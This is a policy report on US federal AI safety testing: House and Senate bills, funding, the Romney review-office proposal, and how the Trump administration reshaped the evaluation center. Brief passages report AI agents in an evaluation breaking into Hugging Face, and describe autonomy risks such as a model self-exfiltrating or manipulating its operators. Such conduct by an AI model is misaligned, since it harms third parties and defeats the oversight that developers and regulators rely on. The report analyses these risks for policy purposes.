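The House Science Committee says it approved H.R. 9363 on June 25 by 29 votes to 0. Members added work on standards for AI agents, proposed by Bill Foster of Illinois, and research on explaining how models reach their outputs, proposed by Foushee. Foushee withdrew another amendment, on child safety assessments.

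George Whitesides, a California Democrat, won an amendment on AI systems that carry out AI research. Such systems could speed up the development of their successors, leaving evaluators less time to test each one. The committee's summary describes the center's task as "evaluating and assessing trends around" this kind of research, but the amendment itself is weaker. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) adds autonomous AI research to the risks that the center can test for under voluntary agreements, and only "as considered practicable and appropriate." The center's separate duty to follow trends concerns AI's ability to contribute to scientific breakthroughs in general.

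Whitesides returned to the subject in August, introducing the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act with Republican Pat Harrigan of North Carolina. It would direct the center to track how AI systems develop later AI models. His office presented the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. MeriTalk reported that the bill would also expand what federal evaluators can request from developers that take part in government testing. A company could presumably still avoid these requests by not participating.

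Most of the debate over H.R. 9363 itself was about money. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He offered another to lift the bill's limit on hiring technical experts. Babin supported more money but did not want the authorization to endanger the bill's progress, and he promised to work with the sponsors on the amount. Obernolte withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

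The bill does not seem to have advanced past committee. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists the committee's approval as the last action, and there is no sign that the text has advanced as part of another bill. Obernolte has also included the center in a much wider draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. If neither measure passes before January 3, 2027, he will have to start again in the next Congress.

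### What the money could test

The proposals in the funding dispute can be roughly compared by assuming that a technical specialist costs the center $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, and that half of the budget goes to specialists. The other half would pay for computing, secure facilities, contractors and administration. Both assumptions are only illustrative.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Specialists it could pay for |
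|---|---|---|
| $10 million | H.R. 9497 and H.R. 8516, each for one year | About 14 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | About 29 |
| $84 million | Minimum recommended by IFP | About 120 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | About 143 |

Fourteen specialists could perhaps run evaluations like the 2024 one of OpenAI's o1, one model at a time, with four or five people on each of the three subjects. The o1 evaluators worked alongside a British team and still wanted more time and resources.

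With $20 million, the center could hire about twice as many people, but H.R. 9363 would also give it much more to do. Counting the Whitesides amendment, the bill names six kinds of risk for the voluntary tests. If 29 specialists were divided among them, each risk would get about five, and nobody would be left to evaluate Chinese models, study attacks on AI systems or help write standards. The director would have to neglect some duties or have the same small team cover several risks. Obernolte called the sum insufficient, which seems fair.

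The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended at least $84 million for the center in a set of proposals on automated AI research. IFP also wanted the center to advise senior officials and frontier developers directly. With that budget, the center could keep about 20 specialists on each of the six risks. If developers agreed, it could also test models from several of them at once and then check whether their fixes had worked.

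H.R. 9363 allows the Commerce Department to bypass normal civil service rules when it hires technical experts for the center and to pay them up to the vice president's salary. This would help the government compete with AI companies, though their pay can be far higher. The bill allows no more than 15 people to be appointed "under this subsection," but the same subsection contains the general power to hire the center's staff. Read literally, the limit of 15 would cover those staff as well as the experts. Roll Call described it as applying only to the technical experts, which is probably what the drafters meant. Even then, a center with $100 million would have to recruit most of its specialists through ordinary federal hiring or borrow them from other employers, as the institute borrowed Rob Reich from Stanford.

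At the 2024 markup, Lofgren said that the United Kingdom was putting ten times as much into its institute as the bill would authorize. That matches the $100 million that Stevens cited, but Stevens may have been describing an investment spread over several years. At CSIS that July, Elizabeth Kelly's interviewer gave an annual figure of about $65 million. By that figure, the British budget would be six or seven times the $10 million in H.R. 9497 and a little over three times the $20 million in H.R. 9363.

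All the sums in these bills are authorizations, so Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, Roll Call reported, the same maximum as in 2024. H.R. 9363 would authorize twice that amount.

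## The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act: a review office in Commerce

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024. His cosponsors were Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, the Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, separate from NIST and its institute. Developers of the largest models would have had to send the office test results before release, and the office could have stopped a release. The bills from Cantwell, Young, Lieu and Obernolte, by contrast, would have left every release decision to the developer.

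### The April 2024 framework

The bill grew out of a framework that Romney, Reed, Moran and King sent on April 16, 2024, to the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The letter (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024) covered four "extreme risks": the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators left fraud, bias and disinformation to other proposals.

Under the framework, developers would notify an oversight body before they began training a frontier model. They would build in safeguards against the four risks, protect the model from theft, and obtain a license before releasing it. The licenses would come in tiers, so a developer might be allowed to publish a low-risk model openly but release a riskier one only to vetted customers.

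The senators did not settle who should issue the licenses. They offered four options:

- a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks;
- the Commerce Department, working through NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security;
- the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and classified information;
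- a new agency, because the risks do not fit neatly into any existing agency's work.

The senators asked for comments by May 17, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compared five proposals for governing frontier AI in *AI Governance at the Frontier* and noted that the framework named no consequences for developers that broke its rules. The bill added consequences but dropped the license.

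| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Notice before training | Required | Not required |
| Release | Only with a license | Allowed unless the office prohibits it |
| Limited forms of release | Tiered licenses | No tiers |
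| Penalties | None stated | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |

Under the bill, a developer could have proceeded unless the government acted to say no, whereas a license requires the developer to wait for approval. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, called this a "presumption of approval." The bill never uses that phrase, but the way the review works creates most of the effect of such a presumption.

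### Which models the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* covers a model that meets three conditions. Its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. It must be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It must also be accessible to users in the United States.

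The third condition looks like a drafting mistake. Most of the developer's duties come before release, when the public cannot yet use the model, so a literal reading of the definition could exclude the models that the office was supposed to review. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the bill nearly pointless, but a developer could have argued for it.

The bill also defines "developer" broadly, to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose). A start-up that adapted a very large open model and sold the result would apparently have had to run the government's evaluation and notify the office. That fits poorly with the bill's statement that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market.

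The coverage could have become too narrow because only Congress could change the definition. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would have recommended any changes to Congress, based on what models can do, but the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until Congress passed another law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, had warned about this problem in its comments on the framework. According to MIRI's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations with an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, and have no obligations to the office. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold itself.

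### Duties during training

The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up the office, and the under secretary in charge one year from enactment to issue most of the rules. Two sets of standards would then have applied while a developer was building a model.

The first covers red-teaming and "other appropriate techniques." The under secretary would write these standards with NIST, the Department of Energy and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks. The standards could address only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but they would cover steps as early as the selection of training data. For example, a developer might have to remove certain material on dangerous viruses before training.

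Section 5(b) calls the standards "required," and section 8(c) obliges developers to implement them and report on how they did so. The sponsors' announcement made these requirements sound gentler than they are, saying that the office would help developers "identify red-teaming best practices." FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* also described this part of the bill as assistance.

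The second set concerns cybersecurity. CISA would develop or choose standards for protecting model weights and other sensitive information, with help from the National Security Agency, NIST and the under secretary. Developers would have to implement these too, and the office could create ways to verify that they had. Section 7 sets no deadline for CISA, so this duty might have started later than the others.

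The bill also covers companies that supply computing power. Owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second would have to report each facility's location and owner. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a center could perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Sellers of certain advanced chips and providers of cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers. The office would not learn from these measures what a domestic developer was training, because S. 5616 has no equivalent to the advance reporting of training plans in Biden's rule.

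### The take-home test

The center of the bill is an evaluation that the government designs and the developer carries out. The sponsors called it a "take-home test."

Section 5(c) directs the under secretary to design the test with eight agencies, including NIST, the National Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services. They would first set a "baseline risk," a measure of how well a person could create one of the five kinds of threat without access to a covered model. The test would then measure how far the new model raised the risk above that baseline. It would also have to be usable for examining the model's weights and the types of training data.

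A test might ask people with some scientific training to plan the production of a toxin. One group would have the internet and small AI models, while the other would also have the new model. If the second group did much better, the model would have raised the risk. Because the baseline excludes every covered model, a developer could not defend a dangerous product by showing that a competitor already sold one just as dangerous. But the baseline would rise as models below the threshold improved, so a new model might appear to add less risk.

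The under secretary would also write standard scoring guides for judging whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient. The bill forbids the under secretary from requiring developers to use the evaluation for any risk outside the five categories.

Before releasing a model, the developer would run the evaluation, notify the under secretary in writing and send in the results. This is practical because the developer knows its model best and already has the computers to run the evaluation. The developer also would not routinely have to give the government a copy of the weights, which someone could steal. Results from different companies would be easier to compare if they all used a common test than if each designed its own.

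### Review and refusal

After receiving the notice, the under secretary could start a review under section 5(d) or let the release go ahead without one. In a review, the under secretary would score the developer's results, decide whether the developer had sufficiently reduced the five risks, and check its compliance with the rest of the law. The developer would have to provide any additional materials the under secretary considered necessary.

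The review had to end within 90 days of the under secretary's "acceptance" of the notice. The bill set no deadline for acceptance, so the office might have gained time by sending back an incomplete notice. After the review, the office had five days to tell the developer the result.

The under secretary could prohibit the release only if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. A developer that ignored the red-teaming standards might face a fine, but not a ban if its model looked safe. The bill uses the word "may", so even a finding of serious risk would not have required the under secretary to prohibit deployment.

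A developer that received a refusal would get an explanation. It could then submit new material for a second review, which the office would have to prioritize and finish within another 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that did both in turn, without delay, could wait 95 days for the first refusal, 95 for the second and 90 for the appeal, or about nine months in all.

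The bill is less clear about whether the developer had to wait for the review before releasing a model. Section 9 bars the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but no clause expressly bars a release during the review. A developer could argue that it had met its duties by running the test and sending the notice, and put the model on sale the next day. Section 8(e) lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation, and a rule requiring notice 90 days before release might have prevented this. Without such a rule, a later prohibition could probably still make a company cut off access through its own website, but it could do little about a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

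MIRI pointed out that more training can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The same model may therefore be acceptable behind a company's own controls and dangerous as a free download. The framework's tiered licenses dealt with that difference directly, but the bill dropped them. Under the bill, the office could prohibit deployment and give technical feedback, but had no stated power to approve one form of release and refuse another.

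### Penalties and money

Section 9 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violating any part of the law or its regulations. The under secretary "shall" issue a fine, but could choose a small one. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law, presumably by ordering a company to stop providing a model.

The prison sentence, of up to 10 years, applies only to someone who knowingly releases a model that the under secretary has prohibited. Executives could therefore face prison if their company released a model after being refused, while a company that never notified the office would risk only a court order and the fine. A company with a popular product might be able to afford $1 million a day.

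The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, compared with $10 million in the House bill of the same year, but doesn't specify a period. The under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay. Each of the eight partner agencies would have to lend at least one employee for a year or more. These resources look adequate for checking other people's test results, but would look much less so if the office had to repeat the tests on every new model, as it might if it stopped trusting the developers.

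### What remained for NIST and its institute

NIST would have helped write the red-teaming standards, the reporting procedures and the evaluation, and would have advised CISA on cybersecurity. Neither NIST nor the AI Safety Institute would have decided whether a model passed. Under Section 6, NIST "may," acting through the institute, give the new office and developers best practices and technical assistance. NIST's director would have reported to Congress on this work within a year.

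The bill would not have put the institute into law either. It mentions the institute by name but does not establish it, fund it or require NIST to keep it open.

The sponsors did not explain in their announcement why they chose a separate office when the framework had suggested using NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the office's structure suggests some reasons. Giving NIST the power to block products could have damaged its voluntary relationship with companies. Decisions about weapons risks also require intelligence and expertise that NIST lacks, which would explain why the head of the office needed a national security background and why eight agencies had a role in its work. The sponsors compared the review with CFIUS, so they evidently had in mind a security screening more than a technical standards process. Senate confirmation would also have made a single official answerable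 for decisions that might cost a company a lot of money.

A drawback of this division is that the new office would have held the authority but would have had to recruit its own scientists, while those with the most experience of testing frontier models worked at the institute. Section 6 allowed the two to cooperate but did not guarantee it.

### If a developer tests badly

The office would have had strong power to judge compliance but less complete power to require testing. It could have made a developer test its own model, but it had no express right to test the model itself. The under secretary could have requested a company's safety framework as additional material for a review, but the bill would not have required the company to keep the promises in it. OpenAI, for example, could still have changed its rule against deploying models rated above "medium."

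The weakest part of the design is that developers test their own models. In the 2024 evaluation of o1, the American testers gave the model ten attempts at each hacking challenge. A developer that allowed only one attempt would probably report a lower score for the same model. This would break the law if the government's instructions specified ten attempts, but if they left the number open, the developer could comply and still give the office a misleading result.

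Detailed instructions would help but could not cover everything. MIRI wrote in its comments that nobody yet knew how to measure whether testers had drawn out the full range of a model's abilities. A developer could follow every instruction with little effort or skill, and the office would struggle to prove that the testing had been poor.

Selective reporting raises a similar problem. Inventing results would be risky because lying to a federal agency is already a crime. But the bill requires the developer to run "an evaluation" and send the results, so a company that tested five versions of a model might claim that it owed the office only the results for the last one. The bill allows, but does not require, regulations that would make developers submit every run, along with the prompts and full transcripts.

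An alert office could still have caught much of this. It could have asked for records during a review, and the broad phrase "additional materials" might have covered access to the model itself. With that access, the office or the institute could have repeated a sample of the tests. A developer could have objected that "materials" means documents, and the bill does not resolve the point.

The bill's timing favors the developer, however, because it ties each review to a notice and gives the office 90 days to finish. If an employee revealed after that deadline that the company had hidden its worst results, the office could issue fines and the Attorney General could go to court, but the under secretary would have no clear way to reopen the review and prohibit the model. The bill also gives such an employee no protection. According to CSET, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September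 2024, would have protected whistleblowers and required outside audits.

In May, MIRI had asked for outside audits, writing that AI labs "should not be responsible for grading their own homework," and it would have accepted the oversight body as the auditor. The bill instead let developers test their own models and had the government review the results. This is still much more than the institute could demand under a voluntary system, and the threat of a spot check might have kept most developers honest. But the office would have relied most on a developer's account in the cases where that account was least reliable.

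### Loss of control

S. 5616 is about people misusing AI. It does not cover loss of control as such, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and "misalignment," but the bill's text does not support the claim about misalignment.

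MIRI gave three examples of what it called risks from model autonomy: a model might launch a cyberattack to gain resources, copy itself out of the developer's systems, or manipulate the people operating it. The government could have tested for the hacking abilities behind the first two, because those abilities pose cyber risks, but it could not have required a general test for manipulation. The baseline also measures what a person can do with and without a model, so it is little help in predicting what a model might do without being asked.

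Another limitation is that the bill tied evaluation to deployment, which it defined as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore have used a powerful model internally for months without triggering the evaluation, although the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards were meant to apply earlier. MIRI wanted tests during training as well as before release, because a model could cause harm while only its developer was using it.

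The office would have had to study unforeseen risks from advanced AI and report to Congress within three years, then at least every two years. Those reports could have covered loss of control, but the office could not have required tests for that risk without a new law.

### Reactions and the end of the bill

In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, praised the bill's combination of a presumption of approval, a 90-day limit and serious penalties. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought the bill would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation." The effect on innovation would have depended heavily on the regulations. Three months is a long time in this industry, and a rule that made every developer wait for the full review period would have slowed development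 considerably. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the bill mainly as a bipartisan starting point for the next Congress.

Federal control over releases had opponents before the bill appeared. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing advanced models in 2023, and IBM had told lawmakers that the country did not need a licensing system. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), IBM vice president Chris Padilla said in June 2024 that the government should instead make developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause. IBM also favored open models because it believed that many outside developers would find more dangers than one company examining its own product.

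Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without making them wait for official approval. It works poorly for the disasters that S. 5616 was meant to prevent, because the damage from a biological attack could exceed what any company could pay, and the victims might never prove which model had helped. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in a report quoted by Roll Call that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. IBM's point about open models is harder to dismiss, because outside experts do find flaws and a prohibition would also keep a model from them, but they cannot recall an open model after finding a flaw in it.

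Romney told Roll Call that June that his proposal was unlikely to pass in an election year, "because we move as slow as molasses." By the time he turned it into a bill, the 118th Congress had 15 days left. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) records no action after its introduction. The bill expired on January 3, 2025, the day Romney retired from the Senate.

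The other four sponsors remained in office, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. In 2026, members of Congress made new proposals to block dangerous releases.

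## How the institute changed under the Trump administration

The AI Safety Institute was 14 months old when President Trump took office in January 2025. Over the next two years, the administration changed the institute's name, duties and leadership by executive decision.

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, along with many other Biden actions, through Executive Order 14148. This ended the order's instructions on red-teaming and benchmarks, which NIST had been carrying out. The institute survived because the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it.

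The institute's future was unclear for several months. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and it did not take part in that month's international AI summit in Paris. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the office largely the same responsibilities. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety."

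### The 2025 task list

Lutnick gave his reasons in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no examples, and the complaint was a weak description of the institute, which had never had the power to regulate anyone.

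The statement gave the renamed center six tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks;
- compare the abilities of American and adversary systems, and follow the adoption of foreign AI;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
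- coordinate evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The second task continued the institute's work on OpenAI's o1, although the center was now to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That focus leaves less room for research on dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as a future system escaping its developer's control. The last task departed more clearly from the institute's earlier work, because a technical office would now help resist other countries' rules.

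Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop wrote that the office's primary role looked "more or less the same," and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of its core mission. In July, Carvao (2025) described a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The task list partly supports both views. The office continued to test American models, but the administration now justified the testing as a service to industry and national security.

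In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. According to NIST, the plan directed the center to work with leading American developers. The purpose of that work was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan also directed the center to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions. These tasks mostly added detail to Lutnick's list, and like that list, they depend on the president's continued support.

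### Evaluations of Chinese models

The center has devoted much of its published testing to Chinese models. It needs no agreement with the developers to test them, because the developers release the model weights and the center can run the models on its own cloud servers.

The first of these evaluations, from September 2025, covered several models from the company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned that their security weaknesses and censorship could create risks for software developers and national security.

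In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. But it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own tests, which included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. CAISI had committed to these tests in advance, so it could not pick tests to suit the result.

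The center combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

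The center converted the ability scores to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

The 2025 report had found DeepSeek behind on cost, but the V4 evaluation found the model cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests used to compare them. V4's cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

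CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. It judged this model, from another Chinese company, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The assessment includes these scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
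|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in browser software | 21 | No score | 41 | 57 |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |

The four models score nearly the same on the science questions, a widely used public test. Their scores differ much more on rewriting programs, which the center measures with a private test that developers cannot train for. This is a good reason for the government to build its own tests, although outsiders cannot easily check results from a private test.

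The center also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards, so these results show the least effort that misuse would take.

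### Agreements with American developers

The center still tests unreleased American models only with the developers' consent. Its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration. NIST's current web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses its newest name and still describes such agreements as voluntary.

The GLM-5.2 assessment gives some idea of what the companies provide. To test ability, the center used versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview without the system-level safeguards that can block dangerous requests or answers in the public versions. OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably given the center special access, which let it measure what the models could do without those blocks. Safeguards built into the models stayed active, so the scores may still understate what a determined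 attacker could get from the models.

Companies including Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. This partly fills the gap left by the first agreements, which covered only two developers.

The center has also agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. This could give the center some practical influence, because a buyer can require tests before purchase. A developer that doesn't want the government's business could ignore this requirement.

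### Testing before release: Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a separate testing program for models with advanced hacking abilities. He had been due to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR described this in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and called the resulting voluntary system "a workable starting point."

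The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. Under that framework, a developer can:

- ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners;
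- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The order sets no minimum period of access, so a developer could offer a few days and still take part. It also bars interpreting this section as authorizing mandatory licensing or any requirement to get permission before release.

The center has only a minor part in this program. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead it and consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting a list of officials that does not name anyone from NIST or the center. Choosing the NSA makes sense for classified cyber tests, since it has expertise and intelligence that the center lacks. But the president put other agencies in charge of a new frontier-testing program while the center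 was already doing similar work.

The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. The order also provides no new money. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results, so the program could let the government learn about safety practices without giving it a right to demand a safety framework.

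Later in June the administration showed that it could go beyond voluntary measures. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the government allowed only citizens to use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber abilities. The center has no authority to demand this. The episode may have made other companies more willing to cooperate with the voluntary program, or more wary of how the government might use what it learned.

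The White House finished the framework on August 3. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the document or said what measures it would use or when companies would begin. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a detailed description of a hacking test could help attackers or let developers train for it. Hiding which agency tests the models and what happens after a bad result is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to accept AI systems based on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence.

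### Directors and a third name

The center's leadership was unstable during the same months. Collin Burns was director for less than a week in April 2026, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, would also serve as the center's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks," but the post was still vacant in November.

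Fall left in the same month that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation of the break-in as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The White House's testing framework followed within weeks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The center later issued practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. They cover the kind of setting in which the break-in began, but developers do not have to follow them.

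In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they keep to it. CAISI would be an obvious candidate, although it has no power to judge compliance. On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance emphasized working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

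On the same day, September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks hardly changed apart from the new term. S. 3952 and H.R. 8516, both introduced earlier in the year, would establish the center under its former name.

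In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter reported that it would include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The center's officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The claim comes from two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, because an office that depends on the president's attention has more to lose by embarrassing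 the administration.

The same story reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Any halt seems to have been temporary or partial, because NIST's list of the center's work includes the incident practices and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. The list also has a draft guide to measuring "uplift," or how much an AI system adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Romney's proposed take-home test would have measured much the same thing. No law required the center to publish its evaluations or to explain why it had stopped.

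### Money and the administration's position in Congress

The center's budget did not grow as its list of tasks did. Congress again appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The Associated Press put the budget at about one-eighth of what the center's British counterpart receives. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The administration has told Congress that it supports the center. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that codification was an "important part of the larger AI agenda," MeriTalk reported. He also wanted the center to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. FedScoop reported that Kratsios agreed the center would benefit from more resources, while Obernolte put its needs at close to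 $100 million a year.

Kratsios's emphasis on standards could matter as much as the funding, because a center that mainly wrote standards could help companies adopt AI and leave dangerous-capability testing to the NSA. Obernolte, by contrast, told the hearing that the center's evaluations were essential to giving the regulators of particular industries the tools they need.

The White House has put more effort into stopping state regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The department later joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. Litigation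 gives the center no obvious role. A president cannot override state laws simply by signing an order, so the administration needed Congress for a lasting rule.

Republican lawmakers worked with the White House on a legislative plan, and the administration released its National Policy Framework for AI in March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework recommended that Congress "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" about national security, in consultation with industry. Congress could follow that advice by strengthening the center or by giving the work to the security agencies. The recommendation is much less specific than Kratsios's support for codification, and it does not call for requiring developers to submit models for testing.

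### Does the center need a statute?

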